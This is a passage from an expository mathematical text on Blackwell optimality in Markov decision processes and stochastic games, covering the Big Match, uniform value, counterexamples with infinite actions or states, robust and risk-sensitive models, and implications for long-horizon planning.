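Blackwell and Ferguson found such a strategy for the Big Match. Max chooses a whole number N and keeps track of m, the number of times Min has played Right minus the number of times Min has played Left. Each day Max ends the game with probability

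1/(m + N + 1)².

With N = 9, the probability that Max risks ending the game is 1/100 on the first day. If Min plays Left on each of the first nine days, it rises to 1 on the tenth. If Min plays Right on all nine, it falls to 1/361. So Max risks ending the game mostly when Min has been playing Left, and waits when Min has been playing Right and therefore paying Max.

To see what this guarantees, we can give Max a score of 1/2 for each day the game continues and, from the day it ends, a score equal to the permanent payment, 1 or 0. Max's expected score on any day is then at least N/(2(N + 1)), whatever Min does. We can prove this one day at a time. The game ends on the first day with probability p = 1/(N + 1)², so the expected score that day is at least (1 − p)/2, which is at least N/(2(N + 1)).

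Now take a later day, and assume that the claim holds for the day before it, for every N. If Min starts with Left, the game ends at once with a payment of 1 with probability p. Otherwise it goes on as if Max had started with N − 1. The expected score is at least

p + (1 − p)(N − 1)/(2N) = N/(2(N + 1)).

If Min starts with Right, the game either ends with a payment of 0 or goes on as if Max had started with N + 1, so the expected score is at least

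(1 − p)(N + 1)/(2(N + 2)) = N/(2(N + 1)).

The square in Max's formula makes the two cases come out the same. (If N is 0, Max ends the game on the first day, and the claim is only that the score is at least 0.)

The actual payments can't fall far below the scores. Max is certain to end the game when m reaches −N, so before the game ends Min has played Left at most N times more than Right. The total payment is thus at most N/2 below the total score. Over the first T days, Max's expected average payment is at least

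N/(2(N + 1)) − N/(2T).

The normalised value is a weighted average of these averages, with the weights given earlier, so it is at least N/(2(N + 1)) − λN/2. The table compares the payoffs Max is guaranteed.

| Strategy | β = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, best for 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Blackwell and Ferguson, N = 9 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.446 | 0.450 |
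| Blackwell and Ferguson, N = 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.490 |

The entries for Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy are lower bounds, so Max may do better. A larger N brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but the strategy takes longer to reach that guarantee. For any ε > 0, Max can choose N so that the strategy is within ε of the value for every β close enough to one.

### Why Max has to remember

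Max should look back at past play, which may seem odd because the game is the same every day until it ends. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman observe in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* that the principle of ignoring sunk costs seems to make the past irrelevant.

Suppose Max's chance of ending the game depends only on the date. Then for any small δ, there is a date after which the chance that Max will ever end the game is below δ. Min, who knows Max's strategy, plays Right until that date and Left from then on. If Max ends the game before the date, the payment is 0 for ever. Otherwise, the payment is 0 every day from that date on unless Max ends the game, which happens with probability below δ. For β close enough to one, the days before the date have almost no weight, so Max gets almost nothing. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy avoids this because Max becomes more likely to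 end the game when Min switches to Left.

Max's memory in that strategy is the single number m, but m can take more and more values as the game goes on. According to Hansen and colleagues, a fixed finite number of memory states is useless if Max doesn't know the date, or if Max updates the memory without randomising. They prove that two states are enough for any ε if Max knows the date and randomises the updates. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that in every finite game a player can come within ε using a number of memory states that grows only like log n over n days, even if the opponent can see the memory. In the Big Match, no fixed number of states is enough if the opponent can see the memory.

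Memory is also unnecessary in the Big Match if Min has to use the same lottery every day. Grand-Clément and Vieille study this case in *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) because in some robust decision processes nature chooses the unknown probabilities once and for all. Suppose Min plays Left with probability y. Max can toss a coin on the first day, end the game if it lands heads, and otherwise continue for ever. Max's expected payoff is y after heads and 1 − y after tails, so the strategy gives Max exactly 1/2 on average at every β.

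They then add a third move for Min, which pays 1/2 and keeps the game going even if Max tries to end it. Max can still get 1/2 by tossing a coin each day, trying to end the game on heads, and never trying again after the first tails. No strategy that depends only on the date gets close to 1/2 for every β near one. Such a strategy decides independently each day whether to try, so its number of attempts can't have the same distribution as the number of heads before the first tails. In another of their games, Max has to react to Min's moves even though Min's lottery never changes.

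### Near-optimal strategies in every finite game

In 1974 Kohlberg extended Blackwell and Ferguson's result to all games in which the state can change at most once. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved it for every finite game. For every ε > 0, Max has a strategy that secures an expected average payment of at least c₀ − ε over the first n days, for every n above some number that doesn't depend on what Min does. Min has a strategy that holds Max to at most c₀ + ε in the same sense. Game theorists call c₀ the uniform value. By the weighted average used above, the same strategies guarantee payments within ε of c₀ for every β close enough to one. They also work when the payment is the long-run average of an endless game, whether defined by its lower or upper limit.

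In Renault's version of the strategy, Max plays each day the stationary strategy that is optimal for a made-up value of λ. Max also keeps a running total, adding each day's payment and 4ε and subtracting the normalised value of the next state at that day's λ. If the total would fall below its starting level, Max resets it to that level. A higher total means a smaller λ for the next day, so Max becomes more patient after good payments and less patient after bad ones, much as in the Big Match.

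The proof follows the normalised value of the current state at the current made-up λ, less a small correction that depends only on λ. Playing optimally for λ keeps the expected value from falling, apart from the effect of changing λ. Bewley and Kohlberg's series limits that effect because it limits how fast values change as λ approaches zero. With the right rule for turning totals into λ, the corrected value rises each day by at least 2ελ in expectation. It can't rise for ever, because payments are bounded. If payments lie between 0 and 1, the expected sum of all the made-up λ's is therefore at most 1/ε, so the total is at its lowest level on only a limited number of days. On the other days, the total changes by the payment minus the value plus 4ε. Since the total never ends up below its starting level, payments must on average nearly match the values, and the losses in the argument add up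 to at most 8ε.

### Games that keep stationary or exact results

Some simultaneous games have a Blackwell optimal pair. In one class that Raghavan lists, the rewards and the transition probabilities are each the sum of a part that depends on Max's action and a part that depends on Min's. Each entry of the table for a state is then also such a sum, so each player has a best action whatever the other does. Neither needs a lottery, and the finite-list proof for players who take turns applies unchanged.

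If only Min's actions affect the next state, Min has a stationary strategy that is optimal for every β close enough to one, but Max may not. In an example of Raghavan's, Min's choice of Left leads to state 1 and Right to state 2. The payments are

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Max plays Top | 3 | 4 |
| State 1, Max plays Bottom | 7 | 0 |
| State 2, Max plays Top | 4 | 1 |
| State 2, Max plays Bottom | 0 | 5 |

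Min has to make Max indifferent between Top and Bottom. Max's choice doesn't affect the next state, so the future payoff is the same in both rows and cancels, and Min plays Left and Right with probability 1/2 each in both states at every β. Max has to make Min indifferent between Left and Right, which lead to different states. State 1 is worth 1 more than state 2, so β doesn't cancel, and Max plays Top with probability (7 + β)/8 in state 1 and (5 − β)/8 in state 2. Because these probabilities change with β, Max has no Blackwell optimal strategy.

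Stationary strategies are enough for long-run averages in a larger class of games. Vrieze shows that if every pair of stationary strategies leads to a single group of recurring states, any limit of discount optimal strategies as β approaches one gives the best long-run average. The Big Match fails this condition because it can settle at a payment of either 1 or 0. If the limiting value is the same from every starting state, discount optimal stationary strategies for β close enough to one are within ε of the best long-run average.

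### Sensitive criteria

In a one-player process, successive orders of the series lead from the best long-run average up to Blackwell optimality. In simultaneous games this sequence can stop at any point. Suppose both players have stationary strategies that are optimal for the long-run average. If Max's strategy stays fixed, Min faces a one-player process, whose value is a ratio of polynomials in β. So at every β near one, Max secures at least c₀ minus a constant times λ, and by the same reasoning Min concedes at most c₀ plus a constant times λ. Vrieze concludes that the series then has no fractional powers of λ with exponent below one, so the square-root example above can't have such a pair of strategies. The absence of fractional powers doesn't guarantee such a pair, since the Big Match has neither.

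Federgruen (1977), in *On the functional equations in undiscounted and sensitive discounted stochastic games*, extends this to every order. If a stationary pair is optimal up to order d, there are no fractional powers up to that order. As with one player, a pair that is optimal up to a high enough order is optimal at every order.

Such pairs can be missing even when stationary strategies give the best average. In an example of Federgruen's, each player chooses between a first and a second action, and Min pays Max 2 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second, 1 if only Max chooses the first and −1 if only Min does. After matching choices, the game spends a day in a second state that pays nothing. Always choosing the first action secures Max a long-run average of 1, and Min can hold Max to 1 by choosing the first action at least a third of the time. But once Max always chooses the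 first action, Min can do better by always choosing the second, which keeps the average at 1 and lowers the bias from the first state from at least 1/4 to 0. Max could then raise the average to 3/2 by switching to the second action. So no stationary pair is optimal at order 0, which refutes a theorem that Sobel published in 1971.

Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987), in *The Bad Match*, construct a game in which the difficulty of the Big Match appears in the running totals instead of the long-run average. When Max continues, Min either pays 2 and takes it back the next day, or takes 2 and pays it back the next day. When Max ends the game, Max receives one last payment of 1 or −1. The long-run average payment is always 0, so the players compare running totals averaged over time. If Min takes 2 and returns it the next day, Max's total is −2 one day and 0 the next, which averages −1. The averaged totals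 therefore behave like the payments in the Big Match, with −1 in place of 0. The value is 0, but if Max ignores what Min has done, Max can't secure more than −1. With a version of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, Max can secure any amount below 0, but no strategy secures 0.

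## Which finiteness assumptions can be dropped?

When two players move at once, they can randomize over their actions, which gives them infinitely many strategies, and a Blackwell optimal strategy may not exist. The same can happen to a single decision maker with infinitely many actions.

### A continuum of actions

Suppose that each day you choose a number a between 0 and 1 and earn 1 + a. With probability a² you then fall into a state that pays nothing forever. If you choose the same a every day, your discounted value satisfies v = 1 + a + β(1 − a²)v, so

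v = (1 + a) / (1 − β + βa²).

The slope of v as a changes has the same sign as 1 − β − 2βa − βa². This expression falls as a rises and reaches zero when (1 + a)² = 1/β. For β of at least 1/4, the only best choice is therefore

a = 1/√β − 1,

and its value is 1/(2√β(1 − √β)). Below β = 1/4, the best choice is a = 1.

| β | Best a | Best value | Value of always choosing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0541 | 10.270 | 10 |
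| 0.99 | 0.0050 | 100.252 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 1,000.250 | 1,000 |

The Bellman equation maximises 1 + a + β(1 − a²)v* over a, where v* is the best value, and this expression has a single peak at the a given above. Every discount optimal strategy, even one with memory, must therefore choose that a on the first day. This a is different for every β above 1/4, so no strategy is optimal at two of these discount factors, and there is no Blackwell optimal strategy.

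The proof for the finite case fails here because it needs a largest crossing point. Always choosing 0 overtakes always choosing a at β = 1/(1 + a), which gets arbitrarily close to one as a falls to 0.

The best choice tends to a = 0 as β approaches one. Always choosing 0 has a gain of 1, while any fixed positive a eventually leads to a fall and so has a gain of 0. But the shortfall of always choosing 0 from the best value is

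1 / (2√β(1 + √β)),

which tends to 1/4. So always choosing 0 isn't even nearly optimal in Blackwell's sense. No other strategy is either, because choosing a positive a on any given day puts at risk a future income worth about 1/(1 − β), and the expected loss grows without limit as β approaches one. The normalised shortfall does tend to 0, so always choosing 0 is Blackwell ε-optimal for every positive ε.

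### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, even an approximate result can fail. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states, finitely many actions and no randomness, in which the best normalised value and the best average over n days tend to different limits.

In the following process, no strategy is Blackwell ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4. Each day you either climb one step, which pays nothing, or stop climbing. If you stop after N steps, you receive 1 a day for N days and nothing after that. The normalised value is βᴺ(1 − βᴺ), which is at most 1/4, and you can get close to 1/4 by choosing N so that βᴺ is about 1/2. At β = 0.99, this means 69 steps. If the process ends after n days, you can stop climbing halfway and average 1/2 a day. But the normalised value of any fixed strategy tends to 0 as β approaches one, because its income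 eventually stops or never starts.

*Average, sensitive and Blackwell-optimal policies in denumerable Markov decision chains* (Dekker and Hordijk, 1988) gives conditions that prevent such failures when the states can be listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Denumerable Semi-Markov Decision Chains with Small Interest Rates* (Dekker and Hordijk, 1991) extends them to processes whose periods have random length. For an ordinary decision process, there are three main conditions.

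- **Compact action sets and continuity.** The actions in each state must form a compact set, so that a sequence of actions can't approach a limit that isn't available. Rewards and probabilities must vary continuously with the action. This rules out a choice of any a below 1 for a reward of a, where no action is best.
- **A bounding vector.** Each state i must have a weight μ(i) of at least 1 such that no reward exceeds a fixed multiple of its state's weight. The expected total weight of the states visited over t periods, starting from i, must also be at most (c₁ + c₂t)μ(i) for some constants c₁ and c₂. Rewards can then be unbounded, for example when the cost of a queue grows with its length. But the condition rules out a process in which state i pays i and leads to state i + 1. Its total over t days grows like t²/2, so its gain is infinite.
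- **A uniform bound on the deviation matrix.** This is the matrix D from Miller and Veinott's algorithm, which turns rewards into biases. A single bound, measured relative to the weights, must hold for the matrices of all stationary strategies. This rules out strategies that take arbitrarily long to settle down. In the continuum example, the expected time before a fall is 1/a², and D has an entry of that size. In the climbing process, stopping after N steps has a bias of N. Neither has a limit.

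The third condition always holds in a finite model, which has only finitely many matrices to bound. It matters because each later coefficient in the expansion of a strategy's value is −D times the one before. If D has a uniform bound, the series of all stationary strategies converge on one common range of small interest rates ρ. Dekker and Hordijk then compare these series in dictionary order. Compactness ensures that some action is best at every order, because the actions still best after each order form a non-empty compact set inside the previous one, and such nested sets have a point in common.

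The bound on D can be hard to check directly. *Recurrence Conditions for Average and Blackwell Optimality in Denumerable State Markov Decision* (1992) replaces it with conditions on how the process returns to certain states. Dekker and Hordijk's 1991 paper applies the theory to a network in which one server serves several queues and customers move between them at random. A Blackwell optimal strategy exists there if the probability of a long service time falls exponentially with its length.

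### States on a continuous scale

Hordijk and Yushkevich's *Blackwell optimality in the class of stationary policies in Markov decision chains* (1999) allows a continuum of states. Their companion paper, *Blackwell optimality in the class of all policies in Markov decision chains* (1999), treats the example of a firm's cash balance. They keep compact action sets, continuity and a bounding function, and add three more conditions.

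The first condition is that the process converges to its long-run distribution at a geometric rate. After t periods, the two distributions can differ by at most Cγᵗ, with the same C and γ < 1 for every stationary strategy. This rules out the continuum example, where the difference shrinks like (1 − a²)ᵗ and a can be arbitrarily small. It also rules out processes that alternate between two states forever, although cycles cause no difficulty in a finite model.

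The transition probabilities must also have a density that varies continuously with the action, and the highest density over all actions, taken at each new state, must have a finite integral. This rules out problems where the decision maker can send the process to any exact point on a line, because a move to a single point has no density.

The last condition is needed only for comparisons with strategies that use memory. At every date, nearly all of the weighted probability must lie in one region of finite size, where its density stays below a fixed bound. This rules out strategies under which the state drifts away without limit or its distribution concentrates ever more tightly around single points. Under this condition, the companion paper proves that a strategy that is Blackwell optimal among stationary strategies is also Blackwell optimal among all strategies. It also gives conditions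 that are easier to check for a particular model, such as a tendency to return from extreme states.

Hordijk and Yushkevich use a weaker definition of Blackwell optimality than the one given earlier. They let the cut-off β₀ depend on the starting state and the rival strategy. The two definitions are equivalent in a finite model, because we can take the largest cut-off, but in an infinite model the difference can matter a great deal.

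For example, suppose the decision maker in state i chooses between 1 today and 1 + 1/i tomorrow, after which the process ends. Waiting is better when β is above i/(i + 1). Always waiting is therefore Blackwell optimal under the weaker definition, but no single cut-off below one works for every state.

The same can happen with a single starting state. Suppose you choose a between 0 and 1 and earn a today. Tomorrow you pay 2 with probability (a + a²)/2, and then the process ends. Your choice is worth

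a − β(a + a²) = (1 − β)a − βa².

Every strategy settles down within two days, so Hordijk and Yushkevich's conditions hold. Choosing 0 is Blackwell optimal under their definition, because it beats any other fixed a once the interest rate ρ is below a. But when β is at least 1/3, the best choice is a = ρ/2, which changes with the interest rate, so no strategy is Blackwell optimal in the stronger sense. Choosing 0 is not discount optimal at any β below one. Hordijk and Yushkevich's theorem guarantees a strategy that does at least as well as each rival once β is close enough to one, but how close can depend on the rival, so at every β some rival may still do better.

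### Hidden states

Rosenberg and colleagues study a decision maker who can't see the state or the rewards and receives only a signal each day, whose probabilities depend on the state and the action. They prove that with finitely many states, actions and signals, a Blackwell ε-optimal strategy exists for every ε > 0.

Since the state is hidden, the decision maker relies on a belief, the probability of each state given the past actions and signals. Even with two hidden states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and a belief may keep improving without ever reaching its limit. In the earlier problem with the hidden condition, work makes a good condition more and more likely but never certain, so no single strategy is exactly optimal for every discount factor near one.

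A single strategy can still be ε-optimal for every ε in that problem. For example, work on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and collect on all other days. The chance of a bad condition tends to 0 because you work infinitely often, and the fraction of days spent working also tends to 0. The average reward therefore tends to 1, the highest possible. Rosenberg and colleagues left open in 2002 whether a strategy that is ε-optimal for every ε always exists.

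The proof of the general result is easiest to follow when there are no signals, because the belief then depends only on the actions taken. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let w be the highest limit of the best n-day average along any sequence of growing n. Take a sequence of increasing horizons whose best averages are within ε of w, and a best plan for each horizon.

A plan that is best for a long horizon may do badly at first, for example if it begins with a long period of work. But each plan has a turning day, and its average reward from then until any later day of the horizon is at least its overall average minus ε. At least about a fraction ε of the horizon remains after the turning day. If fewer days remained, they could not make up for the bad start, since no reward exceeds 1.

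With finitely many states, a belief is a list of finitely many probabilities, so infinitely many of the beliefs that the plans lead to on their turning days must lie within ε of each other. Any plan earns nearly the same average reward from two nearby beliefs, because its expected reward is the average of its rewards from each hidden state, weighted by the belief's probabilities.

This lets us splice the plans together. Each spliced plan follows the plan for the shortest of these horizons until its turning day, then does what a plan for a longer horizon does after its own turning day. The opening therefore has the same length in every spliced plan. Each spliced plan averages at least w − 4ε over any number of days from a fixed minimum up to a limit that grows with the longer horizon.

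We get a single strategy by choosing a first action that infinitely many spliced plans share, then a second action that infinitely many of those plans share, and so on. For any n, the strategy's first n actions match those of some spliced plan with a long enough horizon, so the strategy averages at least w − 4ε over the first n days whenever n is large enough. The normalised value is a weighted average of these averages, so it is also nearly w or better for every β close enough to one.

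With signals, the belief on the turning day is random. Rosenberg and colleagues divide the possible beliefs into finitely many groups of nearby beliefs, and choose plans that reach each group with nearly the same probability. The strategy is randomized, because on the turning day the decision maker draws at random an imaginary past that leads to the same group as the actual belief, and continues as the longer plan would after that past.

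The climbing process shows why the proof needs finitely many hidden states. Plans for longer horizons stop at higher steps, so an opening that climbs only 10 steps can't lead into the second half of a plan that depends on having climbed 100.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

In a robust decision process, nature picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set to make the decision maker's strategy do as badly as possible. If each action in each state has its own set, this is equivalent to a game in which the players take turns. Nature can achieve the worst case using only the corners of these sets, so if there are finitely many corners, the finite proof applies and a Blackwell optimal strategy exists.

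The counterexample in *Beyond discounted returns* uses sets with infinitely many corners. The process starts in a state that pays 0 and can move to a bad state that pays −1 forever or a safe state that pays 0 forever. Nature chooses the probability x of leaving the starting state and the probability of going to the bad state, which can be at most D(x). The normalised loss is the maximum over x of

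βD(x) / (1 − β + βx).

Nature chooses x, and a larger x makes departure faster but less likely to end in the bad state. If D(x) = x(1 − x), the worst x is √λ/(1 + √λ), where λ = 1 − β. It is 1/3 at β = 3/4, 1/4 at β = 8/9 and 1/5 at β = 15/16, and it falls towards 0 as β approaches 1.

The decision maker has two actions, each with its own D, whose graph is made of straight segments with corners on the curve x(1 − x). The corners are at x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, … for action A and at x = 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, … for action B. Between its corners, each graph lies slightly below the curve. When nature's worst x for the full curve is a corner for one action, that action's worst-case payoff is the same as under the full curve, while the other action's is slightly higher.

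| β | Worst x | Loss under A | Loss under B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.321 | 0.333 | A |
| 8/9 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.492 | B |
| 15/16 | 1/5 | 0.595 | 0.600 | A |
| 24/25 | 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.664 | B |
| 35/36 | 1/7 | 0.712 | 0.714 | A |

The better action keeps changing as β rises to one, so neither is Blackwell optimal. But both losses tend to 1, so each action is Blackwell ε-optimal for every ε. *Beyond discounted returns* proves that whenever each action has its own compact uncertainty set, some deterministic stationary strategy is Blackwell ε-optimal for every ε. A deterministic stationary strategy has this property exactly when its worst-case long-run average is the best possible.

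To restore exact optimality, the paper requires the uncertainty sets to be definable, meaning that they can be described using polynomials, exponentials and the elimination of variables. The worst-case value of a stationary strategy is then a definable function of β. A definable function of one variable consists of finitely many pieces, each constant, rising or falling, so two values can't keep crossing as β approaches one. The rest of the finite proof then works as before and also shows that a Blackwell threshold exists, but the paper gives no bound on it.

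Most uncertainty sets used in practice are definable. They usually contain all distributions within some distance of an estimate, and the paper shows that the common distances, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, give definable sets. The D functions in the counterexample aren't definable, because each one meets the curve x(1 − x) at infinitely many separate points.

### When nature doesn't see the action

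In some models, nature makes one choice for all the actions in a state, so it can't adapt that choice to the action taken. The decision maker may then need to randomize, and a Blackwell optimal strategy may not exist even when the uncertainty sets are simple.

Renault's example with the value 1/(1 + √λ) shows that there may be no Blackwell optimal strategy even when the only uncertainty is in a single number. Suppose nature plays Min's part and chooses Left with a fixed but unknown probability q every day. If Max plays Bottom with a small probability ε each day, and Top otherwise, the long-run average is at least 1 − ε. But no strategy guarantees 1. If Max never plays Bottom, nature can always choose Left, and Max gets 0. If Max might ever play Bottom, any q between 0 and 1 leaves a positive chance that the game ends with 0 forever. So for any fixed strategy, some q keeps its normalised value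 below a number less than 1 as β approaches one. The best guaranteed value tends to 1, so for β close enough to one, another strategy guarantees more.

*Beyond discounted returns* left the near-optimal strategies for such models largely unexplored. In 2025, Grand-Clément and Vieille took up the question for games in which the state can change at most once. The uniform value guarantees that near-optimal strategies exist, so they asked how simple these strategies can be when nature always uses the same lottery.

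The positive result covers games that can end only when both players choose from certain subsets of their actions, and always have a chance of ending when both do. For every ε > 0, the decision maker then has a Blackwell ε-optimal strategy with two phases. They start with one lottery over actions and later switch permanently to another, with the same chance of switching each day whatever has happened in the game. The version of the Big Match with a third move for Min, discussed earlier, is in this class, and it shows that a strategy that depends only on the date isn't enough.

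The result fails for some games in which the state changes at most once, because the decision maker has to react to the opponent's moves (see the previous section).

### Decision makers who dislike risk

As an earlier section explained, a decision maker who judges the total discounted reward S by (1/γ) ln E[e^(γS)] with a negative γ can become more willing to take risks as discounting shrinks later rewards.

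Suppose that each day you can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a coin for 4 or nothing, and that γ = −1. At full stakes, the coin toss is worth −ln(1/2 + e⁻⁴/2), or about 0.675, so you take the sure reward. When discounting has multiplied the stakes by s, the two options are equally good if

1/2 + e⁻⁴ˢ/2 = e⁻ˢ,

which gives s of about 0.609. Above that you take the sure reward, and below it you toss the coin. The optimal strategy is to take the sure reward for 5 days at β = 0.9, for 50 days at 0.99 and for 496 days at 0.999, and to toss the coin every day after that. The switch comes later and later as β approaches one, so no strategy is optimal for every β close to one.

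*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, which appeared in January 2026, shows that a weaker result still holds for a finite decision process with a fixed γ other than 0. It assumes that every action gives a positive probability of moving from any state to any other, and of staying put. For each date n, there is then a cut-off βₙ below one such that, for any β above βₙ, using the discount optimal strategy's rule for date n every day gives the best long-run risk-adjusted average reward. In the coin example, the rule for any fixed date is to take the sure reward once β is close enough to one. Doing so every day gives a risk-adjusted average of 1, compared with 0.675 for the coin.

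According to the paper, the proof comes from Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), whose conditions can be much weaker. The proof shows that differences in value between states converge as β approaches one, and their limits solve the optimality equation for the risk-adjusted average.

The theorem gives a cut-off for each date, and these cut-offs can get arbitrarily close to one. In the example, date 50 requires a higher β than date 5, and no β below one works for all dates. Jaquette proved in 1976 that, for any fixed β, some optimal strategy uses the same rule every day from some date on. The paper calls this ultimate stationarity and notes that the eventual rule can differ from the one best for the long-run average. In the example, the eventual rule is to toss the coin, while always taking the sure reward gives the best risk-adjusted average.

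## What does the result offer someone planning for a long horizon?

In a finite decision process with known probabilities, a planner can choose the best strategy knowing only that β is above the Blackwell threshold. The country's threshold is 5/8, which corresponds to an interest rate of 60 per cent a year. Ministers who disagree about whether the right rate is 2 or 10 per cent should therefore all vote to invest heavily at every level.

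A planner doesn't have to settle on a single discount factor. Suppose they think β is either 0.9 or 0.99, with equal probability. A strategy's expected value is then the average of its values at the two discount factors. Always investing heavily has the highest value at both, so it also has the highest average. The same is true for any probability distribution over discount factors above the threshold. This covers a project with a fixed but unknown chance of ending each year. The longer the project survives, the more likely it is that the chance is small, but the best strategy stays the same.

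A planner who can't rule out lower discount factors can use the list showing which strategy is best for each range of β. If the planner knows only that the country's β is above 5/12, heavy investment is best at High and Medium, and a better estimate of β could change the choice only at Low.

Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for problems with "no natural, or known, discount factor". They contrast finance and healthcare, where a β close to one can be a reasonable choice, with problems where programmers introduce β only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce random variation in its estimates.

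### A finite horizon of unknown length

Planners often don't know at the start how many periods T a plan will last. Over T periods, a Blackwell optimal strategy earns a total within a fixed amount of the best possible, however large T is. The average loss per period therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

The proof starts from the fact that a Blackwell optimal strategy σ has the highest gain from every starting state, which *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) also uses in its study of long but finite horizons. Suppose first that the highest gain g is the same from every state, and let b be the bias of σ. No action has a positive advantage over σ when β is close to one, so

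r(i, a) ≤ g + b(i) − Σ p(j | i, a) b(j)

for every state i and action a. Under any strategy τ, the expected reward in a period is thus at most g plus the expected fall in b during that period. Adding this up over T periods, τ earns at most Tg + b(s₁) − E[b(s)], where s₁ is the starting state and s is the state that τ reaches at the end. As an earlier section showed, σ earns exactly Tg + b(s₁) minus the expected bias of its own final state. The two totals differ by at most the span of b.

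For the country the span is 20, so always investing heavily loses at most 20 billion over any number of years, and the true loss is much smaller. Working backwards from the last year shows that a country at High should invest heavily every year except the last, when it should invest lightly because the plan ends before its level can fall. Over T years this earns 8T + 1.5 billion, while always investing heavily earns 8T billion. The loss is therefore 1.5 billion however long the plan is, which averages 0.15 billion a year over ten years and 0.015 billion a year over a hundred. From Low the loss is slightly higher, but never more than 1.7 billion.

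Always investing heavily is therefore not exactly best for any T, because it keeps giving up immediate reward for future prospects even in the last periods, when taking the largest immediate reward is better.

If the highest gain depends on the state, an action can lower the gain and still have a positive advantage at order 0, so the inequality above can fail. The proof works if we replace b with b + Kg, where K is large enough that K times the fall in gain outweighs any such advantage. The loss is then at most K times the largest difference in gain between states, plus the span of b.

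For example, a planner may choose between A, which gives 10 today and 1 a day afterwards, and B, which gives nothing today and 2 a day afterwards. Choosing A lowers the gain by 1 and has an advantage of 10 at order 0, so K is 10. The span of the bias is 2, so choosing B loses at most 12 over any horizon. Over T days, A gives T + 9 and B gives 2T − 2.

| Days | 1 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
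| Total from A | 10 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 39 | 109 |
| Total from B | 0 | 8 | 20 | 22 | 58 | 198 |

The patient strategy, B, is exactly best for every horizon longer than 11 days, because the only choice is on the first day. For a shorter horizon of T days, B falls short of the best total by 11 − T, which is at most 10.

Every stationary strategy with the highest gain stays within a constant of the best total, but the constant can be larger. For example, investing moderately at Low costs the country about 4.2 billion more in the long run. If T is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N, the expected lead of one strategy over another is the average lead that defines average overtaking optimality. A Blackwell optimal strategy is average overtaking optimal, so the expected lead of any rival chosen before N is known is at most an amount that vanishes as N grows.

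### Conditions for choosing without discounting

A planner who doesn't discount can also derive average lead from conditions on preferences. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, the published version of the 2020 paper discussed earlier, proves that three conditions determine how to rank the reward streams of stationary strategies. The first two are among the five described earlier. One is that a stream with more reward in some period and no less in any other is better, and the other is that adding the same stream to two others doesn't change how they rank. The third, which is not one of those five, is that if a stream has long-run average m, receiving m today and starting the stream tomorrow is exactly as good as starting it today.

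Under the third condition, which Jonsson calls the compensation principle, the planner should accept a stream's average daily reward as compensation for delaying it by a day. For the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, …, that is exactly 1.

The conditions determine which of two streams is better. Suppose u and v have the same long-run average, and let L be the stream of u's lead in running total after each period. The difference u − v in each period is the change in the lead, so u − v equals L − (0, L), where (0, L) is L delayed by one period. By the second condition, u is at least as good as v exactly when L is at least as good as (0, L). By the third, L is as good as (m, L), where m is the average of L. By the first, (m, L) is at least as good as (0, L) exactly when m is at least 0. So u is at least as good as v exactly when its average lead is not negative. The averages exist because the expected rewards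 of a stationary strategy settle into a repeating cycle. If the long-run averages of u and v differ, the conditions imply that the stream with the higher one is better.

The conditions therefore select average overtaking optimality, which is slightly weaker than Blackwell optimality. They also guarantee that some stationary strategy is best among stationary strategies.

The result depends heavily on the compensation principle. Jonsson's alternative keeps the five conditions described earlier and adds two. One requires the planner to be able to compare any two streams from stationary strategies, and the other is a form of continuity. Jonsson concedes that these two were added out of necessity, not for any ethical or economic reason. Requiring the planner to compare all possible streams would be too much, because Lauwers proved in 2010 that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that compares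 all streams of 0s and 1s, satisfies the first condition and treats all periods equally.

All these conditions apply to expected rewards. A planner who accepts them prefers an equal chance of receiving 1 or 4 to a sure 2, though a risk-averse planner might choose the sure 2.

### Impatient planners and wrong models

In some processes the threshold is higher than any realistic β. In the medical model with 30 states, it was above 1 − 10⁻²⁰. If a period is a day, a patient would have a β that high only if they expected to live for more than 10²⁰ days, far longer than the age of the universe. The constant in the T-period comparison can also be impractically large. In the process with repeated attempts, where each attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a Blackwell optimal strategy followed for a thousand periods would lose hundreds and almost certainly gain nothing.

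A planner can check whether a Blackwell optimal strategy suits their discount factor β by calculating the threshold above which it stays best for the actual process, since the general bounds are often far too strict. If the threshold is still too high, the planner can use the strategy that is best over the realistic range of β.

The model may also be wrong, and small errors matter more to patient planners. Suppose that in the model a machine earns 1 a day forever, but the real machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for good at the end of each day. At β = 0.99 the error is modest, since the machine is worth 91 and the model gives 100. At β = 0.9999 the machine is worth 909 and the model gives 10,000.

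A planner can guard against such errors with a robust decision process, which usually still has a Blackwell optimal strategy if each action in each state has its own uncertainty set. *Beyond discounted returns* proves that, at any fixed β, the best guarantee is the same whether nature chooses the probabilities once or can change them in every period. The same strategy therefore gives the best guarantee even if the probabilities drift over time, as long as they stay within their sets. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the model, such as a new state or a probability outside its set.

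Some changes make the old model irrelevant, so earlier choices no longer matter. If such a change is equally likely in every period, the planner can treat it as a chance that the process ends and include it in β. Always investing heavily is still best for a country that expects its model to last more than 8/3 years.

Someone who discounts heavily has no reason to act as if β were close to one, though the loss from doing so can be fairly small. At β = 0.5, a country at Low that invests heavily gets a value of 4.1 billion instead of 4.6 billion.

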